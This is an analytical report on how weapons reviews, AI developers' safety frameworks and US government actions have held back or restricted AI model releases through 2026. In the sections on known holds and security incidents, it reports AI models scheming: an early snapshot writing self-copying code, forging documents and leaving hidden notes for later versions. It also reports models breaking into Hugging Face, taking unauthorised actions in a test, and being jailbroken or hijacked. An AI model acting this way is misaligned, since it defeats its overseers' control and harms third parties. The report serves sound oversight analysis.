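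But the lawyers have reasons to be accommodating too. The British reviewers are serving officers from the navy, army and air force, usually posted for three years, so their next job will probably be elsewhere in the same armed forces. They have some protection because they are outside the individual services' chains of command. Their constant contact with procurement teams helps them understand the weapon, but it may also make them reluctant to reject a project that colleagues have worked on for years. The second signature should catch mistakes, but it offers less protection against pressures that both lawyers share.

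Urgency makes refusal harder still. When troops need a weapon quickly, British lawyers can give their advice orally and write the full review later. By then the troops may already be using the weapon, and an objection would mean taking it away from them during a war.

Political leaders can also make legal objections riskier for the lawyers who raise them. In February 2025, the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, dismissed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, saying that he didn't want lawyers to be roadblocks. The dismissals weren't presented as a response to any weapons review, but those lawyers' offices have traditionally been responsible for such reviews. Their staff now have a reason to hesitate before telling a commander that a weapon is unlawful.

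### Autonomous weapons and Directive 3000.09

The United States has an additional review for autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human input. Under Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, senior Pentagon officials must approve such a weapon before formal development begins and again before the armed forces deploy it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the directive also requires that the weapon's hardware and software be tested and that trained operators can readily understand its controls.

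This looks like a strong veto on paper, because a weapon cannot go ahead without explicit approval. But the directive excludes early research and experiments, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive most of the review for an urgent military need.

Defences against sudden or overwhelming missile attacks are also exempt from the senior review if a human supervises them, and since 2023 the supervisor can be elsewhere on the network. The US Army's Patriot system, which has such an automatic mode, shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, killing three crew members. The 2023 version also exempts weapons that defend a drone or other uncrewed vehicle, if they target equipment and not people. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy researcher, told Breaking Defense that this could cover almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory. Even the limit to equipment is vague, because enemy tanks usually have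 people inside.

In 2019, seven years after the directive was first issued, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review. A refusal rate therefore cannot be calculated for those years. Either no project had reached the stage that requires a review, or those that reached it had received waivers. The directive may have deterred some projects, but developers could also have avoided review by staying within the exemptions or keeping their work experimental.

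The Pentagon has since become less open. When campaigners asked in early 2023 how it had used the process, it said it couldn't comment on specific weapons. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (June 2026) described the department as "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive. It is therefore unclear how many weapons have gone through the review since 2019, or how many have failed.

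Several experts thought the 2023 revision made approval easier. Under the older version, officials often didn't know how to start a review. The revision gave them a flowchart and a permanent working group to advise them. Clearer rules also make it harder for a project to get through by accident, so they don't necessarily weaken a review. But the Pentagon official responsible for the policy said the directive doesn't prohibit any particular weapon.

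On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive within 90 days and review it annually after that. The order, NSPM-11, is meant to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", as quoted by Senator Ruben Gallego's office. A week later, Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth to ask how the department would protect soldiers and civilians if the new version shortened testing. He warned that hasty changes could lead to friendly fire, and that allies might close their bases to American forces after an accident.

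Annual revision could also help, because a directive written for the systems of 2023 may not suit those of 2026. But a review is a weak constraint if the organisation it binds can rewrite it every year and has leaders who mainly want speed.

In June, the US Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the existing review into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Operators would have to be able to supervise and stop an autonomous weapon, and the weapon would have to record how it chose its targets. The Pentagon would also have to keep a register of failures and near misses, which would help show whether the reviews let dangerous weapons through, even if the reviews stayed secret.

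However, the bill gives much of the testing to an office whose budget the Pentagon had proposed to cut by two thirds. It also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that Hegseth proposed the new command in October, and that by December an internal memo had set deadlines for organising it. Reviewers will soon have to deal with a large organisation whose success depends on deploying the weapons they review.

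### What AI makes harder to review

Buchan explains why a military lawyer may struggle to judge an AI-enabled weapon even with honest help from engineers. The weapon may distinguish soldiers from civilians very accurately in tests, but if its developers can't explain how, the lawyer can't be sure that it will do so elsewhere, particularly if its training data left out the conditions there. An enemy might also trick the weapon, for example by changing a school bus's appearance so that it is classified as a military vehicle.

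He thinks the technical experts should have to convince the reviewer that the system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they can't, the reviewer may restrict the weapon to defence, to stable surroundings, or to use under direct human control. If those limits are impossible or inadequate, the reviewer may conclude that the armed forces cannot deploy it. This would place the burden of proof on the weapon's developers, much as drug law places it on the manufacturer. Article 36 doesn't clearly do so, and a ministry in a hurry could read it less strictly.

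Buchan's example of a conditional clearance is an autonomous vehicle with a machine gun. In tests, it identifies targets accurately when it drives slowly over firm ground in good weather, but does much worse at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. The reviewer could clear it with a checklist for commanders to use when deciding whether to deploy it. Such a condition affects how soldiers use the weapon only if they can follow it in battle, when they can't choose the weather and may not be able to slow down.

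Updates also complicate weapons reviews. Buchan argues that a weapon needs a new review only after a material change, such as when software that defended a country's own networks gains the ability to attack an enemy's. This rule saves work, but it is hard to apply to a system that keeps learning, because its behaviour may change materially without anyone deciding to modify it. Australia plans to review autonomous weapons throughout their lives, which seems safer for such systems but needs far more lawyers and testers.

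States also disagree about which software to review. Israel's Lavender system marks people as suspected militants, and human analysts then decide whether they are lawful targets. Buchan thinks Article 36 covers such systems because they directly affect attacks, and the British ministry reviews software that processes target data. But he says the United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so similar American software could escape legal review if officials treat it as separate from the weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for treating the whole chain from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system.

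In *Article 36 reviews and addressing Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a paper for the campaign group Article 36, Minor (2016) argues that countries reviewing the same autonomous weapons technology separately could reach different conclusions, and that no national lawyer should decide for everyone how much control over killing to hand to machines. She wants international rules on these weapons as well as better legal reviews. For weapons reviews in general, she suggests publishing some results, letting independent bodies enforce compliance, and starting a new review automatically when evidence of harm appears.

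Much of this disagreement is about what a reviewer may consider. Buchan reads Article 36 as requiring a legal assessment, not an ethical one. Some lawyers think the "principles of humanity" mentioned in the protocol are a separate legal test, which could justify refusing a weapon that kills people without human control. Buchan thinks they only help to interpret other rules. If he is right, a reviewer could carry out the review correctly and still clear a weapon that much of the public finds unacceptable.

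### A ministry and an AI company

A company that evaluates its own AI model has a similar conflict of interest, because the evaluators' colleagues want to release the model. Like the Dutch weapons reviewers, the evaluators can also warn a development team early, so that the company can fix or drop a model before any formal decision.

An AI company's reviewers are in some ways in a weaker position than military lawyers. Military lawyers apply treaties that their ministry cannot rewrite alone, whereas an AI company sets most of its own thresholds. A company may also lose revenue by holding back a model, whereas a ministry loses money if it buys a weapon it cannot lawfully use. But AI developers publish many of their evaluation results and sometimes announce that they have postponed or narrowed a release, so outsiders can count at least some of these decisions.

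## AI developers' own evaluations: what they have held back

AI developers sometimes postpone a release because of their own tests. The best-documented case is Astra, a model that OpenAI held back in August 2026.

### How a framework is meant to stop a release

A frontier safety framework starts with a capability threshold. Under OpenAI's framework, a model is a "Critical" cybersecurity risk if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

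The developer then tests whether the model has reached the threshold. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule this out for Astra. It paused any internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, but kept testing the model. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in its training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent ones. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra was its first Critical model, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026).

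The threshold determines which safeguards the model needs. Under the rule METR quotes, a Critical model needs safeguards during development as well as before release, while a model at the lower "High" level needs them only before release. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably, added monitoring that can stop it mid-task, and initially limited its most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers.

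Finally, OpenAI itself decides whether its safeguards are good enough. It requires them to "sufficiently minimize" the risk but sets no number. When testers used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. The real risk is probably lower, because OpenAI also monitors conversations and restricts suspicious accounts.

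### Who decides, and what happens if a rival goes first

Under their own frameworks, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each decide whether to release a model. The frameworks differ more on whether the company must withhold a dangerous one.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group; the board can reverse them | An internal governance body |
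| Is a hold mandatory? | Only in two situations, which depend on rivals | Yes, until the company judges that it has sufficiently minimised the risk | Yes for broad release, until the body approves a safety case |
| If a rival releases first | The duty to delay can lapse | The company may adjust its requirements | No specific exception known, but the company stresses that others must act too |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains the weakest duty of the three. Anthropic promises to delay a "highly capable" model if it has a clear lead and can't yet make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. It also promises to delay if every rival with such a model has strong safety measures and Anthropic hasn't matched them. Neither promise applies if Anthropic is level with even one rival that lacks such measures, which is probably when the temptation to rush is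 greatest. In that case, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause.

The "highly capable" condition is also hard to meet. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI research by models plausibly doubles the pace of progress. For example, if models would normally become nine times better in a year by some measure, doubling the pace would make them 81 times better. In July 2026, Anthropic specified that a steady or slowing pace wouldn't count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI.

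METR has since estimated that Anthropic's models are improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of AI, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). This estimate isn't directly comparable to Anthropic's threshold, though it sounds close, because Anthropic's test covers capabilities overall and uses a different baseline. Anthropic decides whether a model has passed the test, and therefore whether the company has a duty to delay.

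Anthropic has some internal checks. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board, must approve the risk report if the company justifies going ahead mainly by arguing that other companies' models are already dangerous. But Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months rather than with each release. Outside reviewers can criticise a report but can't block a model.

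OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a clearer rule, with an exception for competition. According to The Decoder, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that overall risk doesn't increase. This condition may not be very restrictive, because a company can argue that a second dangerous model adds little risk once the first is available.

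Google DeepMind's framework requires an internal body to approve a safety case before any broad release, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' policies. A safety case is a documented argument that a model is safe enough. Google also notes that its security measures bring their full benefit only if the rest of the industry adopts them. In an earlier version, from February 2025, Google went further and said that its own adoption of the framework might depend on what others did.

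### Commitments that developers have weakened

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, having already made several smaller changes to its policy. The 2023 version required stronger safeguards for a model that could copy itself and survive without human help. In October 2024, Anthropic turned that threshold into a "checkpoint", which leads only to more tests and faster preparation of safeguards. It also lengthened the interval between full evaluations from three months to six, saying that frequent testing had left teams too little time to improve the tests.

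On 14 May 2025, Anthropic stopped requiring its security standard to protect against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it released under that standard. Anthropic argued that the few employees able to steal a model added little to the risk. That may be true, but a developer that can lower its own requirements just before a release is less likely to have to block it.

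OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, allowed the company to release a model only if its risk score was "medium" or below after safeguards. The 2025 version replaced this limit with a judgement about whether the safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI also stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk, according to *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025).

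In September 2025, by contrast, Google added harmful manipulation to the risks its framework covers. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes new thresholds, introduced in April 2026, that lead the company to assess some risks earlier. Still, Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use Anthropic's retreat as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

### The known holds

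The table lists the main documented cases of developers holding back a release, along with pauses in training and limits on internal use. It is probably incomplete, because a developer can postpone a model without telling anyone.

| Date | Developer and model | Trigger | Did an evaluation cause it? | Length | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | OpenAI, GPT-2 | Fear that people would misuse it to generate false text | Partly | 9 months | Released in stages |
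| August 2022 | OpenAI, GPT-4 | Planned safety work after training | Partly | 7 months | Released in March 2023 |
| December 2023 | Google, Gemini Ultra | Safety checks and further training | Partly | 2 months | Released in February 2024 |
| June 2024 | OpenAI, GPT-4o voice mode | Content safeguards and server capacity | Unclear | 1 month | Released to a small group first |
| By May 2025 | Anthropic, early Claude Opus 4 | Apollo Research's tests for deception | Yes | Unknown | Retrained; final version released |
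| July 2025 | OpenAI, open-weight models | Need for more safety tests | Partly | About 3 weeks | Released in August |
| February 2026 | Anthropic, Mythos | Ability to find security flaws | Yes | Up to 4 months | Limited to partners from April; general release in June |
| Summer 2026 | OpenAI, training of several models | Break-in at Hugging Face | No | 2 weeks; longer for the largest run | Resumed under stricter controls |
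| Summer 2026 | Anthropic, training of unreleased models | Two security incidents | No | Several weeks | Staff moved to security work |
| August 2026 | OpenAI, Astra | Cybersecurity tests | Yes | At least 25 days | Cleared, with limits on access |
| By September 2026 | OpenAI, unnamed model | Part in the Hugging Face break-in | No | No end announced | Deactivated |
| November 2026 | Anthropic, new frontier models | Inadequate safeguards against misuse | Yes | Not stated | Some launches postponed |
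| November 2026 | Anthropic, internal use of a frontier model | Unfinished tests and monitoring | Partly | Not stated | Limited use by staff |
| November 2026 | Anthropic, training of its next model | Higher standards for security and alignment | No | At least 6 weeks | Training due to start in January |

### Opus 4 and Mythos

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, examined an early version of Claude Opus 4, saved during training. When Apollo gave it a strong goal, this version sometimes tried to write self-copying programs, forge legal documents and leave hidden notes for later versions of itself. Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy it, even internally. Anthropic published this advice in the system card, its report on the model's tests, when it released the finished model on 22 May 2025. Anthropic said that the early version had been too willing to follow harmful instructions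 and that further training had largely fixed the problem.

Apollo's advice worked much like a Dutch weapons reviewer's early warning. But developers make many snapshots and release few of them, so the advice may not have stopped anything Anthropic would otherwise have released. There is also no public evidence that it delayed the launch.

Mythos is a stronger case, because Anthropic kept a capable model from most customers. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says Anthropic first had models of this class in February 2026 but made them generally available only in June, once it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. Before then, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use them. Amodei thinks Anthropic lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by waiting (quoted in Constantin 2026, *I take responsibility*).

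Some of those four months would have gone into ordinary testing anyway. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April but judged it too good at finding security flaws for general release. On 9 June it released Fable 5, which has similar capabilities, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. The hold therefore lasted roughly two months from the announcement, though the US government restricted Fable 5 within days of its release.

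Holding back Mythos gave partners time to find and fix software flaws before attackers could use similar models. By October, Anthropic thought that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, was nearly as good as Mythos at exploiting such flaws. Even a successful hold may therefore protect people only until another developer catches up.

### Pauses after security incidents

In the summer of 2026, during an internal test, several OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on its latest models for two weeks and postponed its largest planned training run until 28 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company also expanded its monitoring, which adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

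Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic paused some training for several weeks after two incidents, including one in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a British government cybersecurity test. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). The reassigned teams had to meet security criteria before returning to their usual work.

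These pauses were probably expensive, but they are weak evidence about whether evaluations can stop a model in advance, because in both cases the models had already done something the companies hadn't authorised. The tests were meant to reveal dangerous behaviour safely, but instead gave the models an opportunity to cause harm.

### Anthropic's three pauses in November 2026

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) describes several steps Anthropic took to slow down. Press accounts differ on what the company paused, partly because the essay covers three separate decisions.

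First, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, which detect and block dangerous requests, weren't good enough for more capable models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Of the three decisions, this is the most similar to a drug regulator's hold, because the company tested a safeguard, found it inadequate and postponed some launches. Amodei did not say how long the pause would last.

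Second, Anthropic limited its own staff's use of a frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. Third, it delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports the six weeks as a delay to the model's public release, but Amodei's essay describes a delay only to pretraining.

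Amodei said no incident had led to the training delay. Anthropic wanted more time to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment, and would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January. He called the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, six weeks would be nearly half its lead.

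It is harder to tell how much progress Anthropic lost to the delay. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and planned to spend the time on later stages of training. If so, the delay might set Anthropic back by much less than six weeks. Another reader replied that Anthropic would be taking a big risk by announcing a false pause, because an employee could expose it.

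Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, less than two weeks after the company went public. Other news could have caused the rise, but investors evidently didn't see the announcement as a disaster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, and sometimes has less choice than outsiders can see.

Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to improve future models, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). The hold is short, but it would apply to internal use, which most release decisions don't affect.

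Anthropic took these steps even though its current policy contains the weakest duty to delay. The steps therefore most likely came from the judgement of its leaders, who could decide differently next time. OpenAI's hold on Astra is better evidence that a written threshold can affect a release, because the company published the definition of "Critical" long before Astra came close to it.

### Commercial and technical delays

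Delays attributed to safety often have other causes too. When Google announced Gemini Ultra in December 2023, it said it was still completing safety checks and refining the model. In June 2024, OpenAI postponed GPT-4o's voice mode to improve the model's refusal of certain content and to prepare its servers for millions of users. Either company might have needed the extra time even without safety concerns.

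OpenAI twice delayed the 2025 release of its open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, attributed the first delay to an unexpected research result and the second, in July, to the need for more safety tests. OpenAI couldn't recall the models after releasing them, so it had a strong reason to test them thoroughly. Before the release, it trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and concluded that even this version didn't reach OpenAI's High threshold.

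### Releases that didn't wait

Some companies have gone ahead before completing their reviews. Microsoft later confirmed to The New York Times that in late 2022 it had tested an early version of GPT-4 in Bing in India without prior approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI. In 2024, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its main safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date. OpenAI acknowledged the pressure on staff but said it had completed the tests.

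In other cases, the public evidence was late or missing. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 as an experimental model and published the model's first safety report about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 that July and published a safety report in August. OpenAI published no separate safety report for GPT-4.1 because it didn't consider it a frontier model.

Google said it had tested its model before release, and a late report doesn't prove otherwise. But no outside body had to see the results first, so the default rule was closer to the one for American chemicals before 2016 than to the one for drugs.

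### Has a developer ever abandoned a finished model?

The closest case to a developer withholding a model after its own evaluation is the unnamed OpenAI model that played a key role in the Hugging Face break-in. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI has deactivated it. The company hasn't said whether the model was ready for release, or whether it might reuse the model in a later one. An incident also led to this decision, so it isn't a clear example of a pre-release evaluation stopping a release.

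In August 2026, Anthropic said it had no plans to release "Model 2", which seemed to be more powerful than Mythos. But Anthropic described it as one of many exploratory models it had never intended to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic's staff were still using it heavily for coding and other work.

In 2023, Meta kept Voicebox, a specialised speech generator rather than a frontier model, private because people might misuse it. In 2025, it postponed Behemoth, its largest language model at the time. The New York Times reported that Meta had finished training Behemoth but was disappointed by its performance, so the delay is better evidence about commercial standards than about safety.

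A real refusal to release a model may become more likely. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources, who said many employees doubt that the companies can safely release their most powerful internal models. Some people at the companies and elsewhere want to stop training new models, while others think the problems are fixable. One option under discussion is to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

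A company that kept a model internal would never have to announce a refusal to release it, because it could keep saying that the model wasn't ready. It would still face many of the risks. For example, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face without any public release. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

### Why there is no refusal rate

Nobody can yet reliably calculate how often developers' evaluations stop a release, because companies don't publish complete lists of the models they have evaluated. It is also unclear what to count as a release, since a single model may appear as a preview, in several sizes, with and without certain safeguards, and then in updated versions.

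Suppose a developer plans 20 releases in a year and holds back two for safety reasons, a hold rate of 10%. If 12 of the 20 were small updates that didn't need a full evaluation, and both held releases were among the other eight, the rate for those eight is 25%. Neither figure includes snapshots that the developer retrained after a bad result, or projects it dropped before testing.

The known cases of models being held back are also a biased sample. A company has more reason to publicise a delay that makes it look responsible than to mention a model it dropped after failed tests. To calculate how often models are held back, outsiders would need a register of every model that entered a full evaluation, with the date of each decision and the reasons for any delay.

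## Government review of AI models: what officials have held back, and by what authority

In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to take two AI models offline and persuaded OpenAI to limit the release of a third. No US law lets officials block new AI models the way the FDA can block new drugs. The government used export controls against Anthropic and only made a request to OpenAI.

| Date (2026) | Government action | Trigger | Length | What changed before wider release |
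|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 May | Testing agreements with three more developers | Planned expansion of existing programme | Ongoing | No changes announced |
| 2 June | Executive Order 14409 | Mythos's ability to find security flaws | Up to 30 days' early access to each model | Depends on the model |
| 12 June | Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Outside report, by Amazon researchers | 18 days | New safeguard on Fable 5; Mythos 5 restored only for some organisations |
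| By 24 June | Request to limit GPT-5.6 | Officials' concern about its capabilities | About 12 days of limited release, from 26 June | No changes announced |
| August | Framework for voluntary testing | Deadline in the executive order | Ongoing | Framework unpublished |

### Testing by agreement

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models before release if their developers agree. It announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often give CAISI versions with weaker safeguards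 or none, so that testers can see what a model could do for someone who bypassed its safeguards.

We can't calculate a refusal rate from these 40 evaluations, because CAISI has no power to refuse a release. NIST says the agreements lead to "voluntary product improvements", which can be useful. In 2025, for example, OpenAI said CAISI had found a way to hijack ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer for its user, and that the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaw within one business day. But a quick repair takes a developer little effort, so it doesn't show that the developer would postpone a profitable model on CAISI's advice.

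### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed an executive order on AI on 2 June, after abruptly postponing a nearly identical one in late May (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). The order directs officials to develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks (Federal Register, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*). The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners.

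SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026) describes the government's 30 days of access as coming before public release, but under the order they come before the release to partners. The difference matters if partners get a model long before the public does. Anthropic announced its partners' access to Mythos about two months before it released a similar model to the public. On that schedule, the government could have had a model for about 90 days before the public did.

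The May draft would have given the government access up to 90 days before the partners, and some people in the industry wanted 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026). The delay could be shorter than the access period, because a developer can do its own testing during the same weeks.

The order's section on frontier models does not authorise a mandatory licence or any other compulsory approval. But it doesn't forbid officials from restricting a model under another law, and a separate clause preserves agencies' existing powers. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

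### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and Mythos 5 had fewer. The US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Nobody had found a "universal jailbreak", a single technique that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

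On 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from using either model. American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off access for everyone.

The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that officials had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used the model to find several software flaws. In one case, Fable also wrote code that showed how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic gave the same problem to eight other models, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5, and all of them could write an equivalent demonstration.

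If Anthropic's tests were sound, the report was poor evidence that Fable was unusually dangerous. Officials may have worried instead that a trick that worked on a minor task would also work on a serious one. Anthropic answered that it deliberately blocks many harmless requests as a safety margin, and that the trick only got past those blocks. It also says CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the incident and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This suggests the directive didn't come from the government's own technical evaluation.

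Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also made Fable 5 refuse harmless coding requests more often. On 26 June, the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became publicly available again the next day, though Anthropic continued to consult officials about giving Mythos 5 to other partners.

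Fable 5 was removed after release, then cleared with conditions. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks and computing power for its tests. The controls lasted 18 days, about a tenth of a six-month commercial life.

The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*). These controls are powerful because the government can impose them quickly and Congress has exempted them from much of the usual court review of agency decisions. But they are badly suited to judging whether a product is safe. They restrict who may receive a technology, so an order aimed at foreigners also deprived Americans of the model.

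### GPT-5.6

OpenAI showed officials its plans for GPT-5.6 and the model's capabilities before launching it. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, then asked the company to release the model first to a short list of trusted partners. On 24 June, Sam Altman told his staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026). Stan reports that the government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

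OpenAI released the limited version of GPT-5.6 on 26 June. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. Officials considered the model about as capable as Anthropic's restricted models, according to NBC Palm Springs' *White House Requests OpenAI Restrict Release of New GPT 5.6 Model* (2026). The government published no test results and OpenAI announced no new safeguard in return for approval, so it is unclear whether officials used the 12 days to test the model, protect vulnerable systems or decide what to do.

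GPT-5.6 is the clearest case of a government holding back an AI model before its general release. OpenAI was not legally required to follow the government's request, but it had just seen Anthropic lose two models overnight, and it complied. It objected that this kind of government control shouldn't become the default, and argued that keeping the model from people who defend computer systems would leave those systems more exposed.

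Hostility to Anthropic is unlikely to be the whole explanation for the government's action against it, because within two weeks officials also restricted a rival that had its own contract with the Defense Department. There are still grounds to suspect that politics played a part. The department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February, and the government responded drastically to a minor finding.

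### A licence in all but name?

The White House finished its framework for voluntary testing by the 1 August deadline but wouldn't disclose its contents or who had seen it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). On 4 August, staff from the largest AI companies reviewed it at the White House. Three people familiar with the framework said it covered the top American models and exempted open-weight ones (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). The exemption covers the releases that are hardest to reverse, although open-weight models were less capable at the time.

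A coalition of groups from the left and right wants the government to publish the framework. Developers of open models were largely left out of the preview, and *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) argues that the secrecy favours the big companies that have read the rules. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that as of 13 October the framework was still unpublished and outsiders didn't know exactly which models it covered.

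Adam Conner also wrote the most detailed case against the new system, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, for the left-leaning Center for American Progress. He argues that officials now decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it, although Congress never gave them that authority. A company that has seen what happened to Fable 5 can't safely refuse a "voluntary" request. Conner also warns that, under secret rules, a president could give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election, or hold back one company's model while letting a competitor release its own.

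The government's case rests mainly on the danger of cyberattacks. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) says that the new models can find unknown software flaws, write working attacks and carry out complex operations with little human help. If so, even a few weeks' warning could let hospitals, banks and power companies repair their systems before criminals get the same tools. The administration can also point out that the order keeps participation voluntary and doesn't authorise licensing. The tests might help attackers, which is a good reason to classify them, but this doesn't explain why the procedure and the deadlines are secret.

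Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick weakened the claim that the system is voluntary when he wrote, as the export controls ended, that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Critics who dispute that claim are largely right about how the system worked in June, when two leading developers waited for officials' permission. But a company may still legally release a model unless the government acts. Companies therefore face some of the power of a licensing authority without the published standards, deadlines and way to appeal that a real licensing system would have.

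The two sides disagree less about whether the government should have the power to restrict models. Conner thinks the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that Congress may need to let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure and court review. Anthropic opposed the action, but it also supports letting the government block unsafe models under a transparent process set by law.

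### Britain: early access without a veto

The UK's AI Security Institute has tested many frontier models before release, but it relies on developers to provide them and can't stop a launch. It influences developers through its findings. In 2025, OpenAI said that the institute's testers had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and that these reports led it to make changes.

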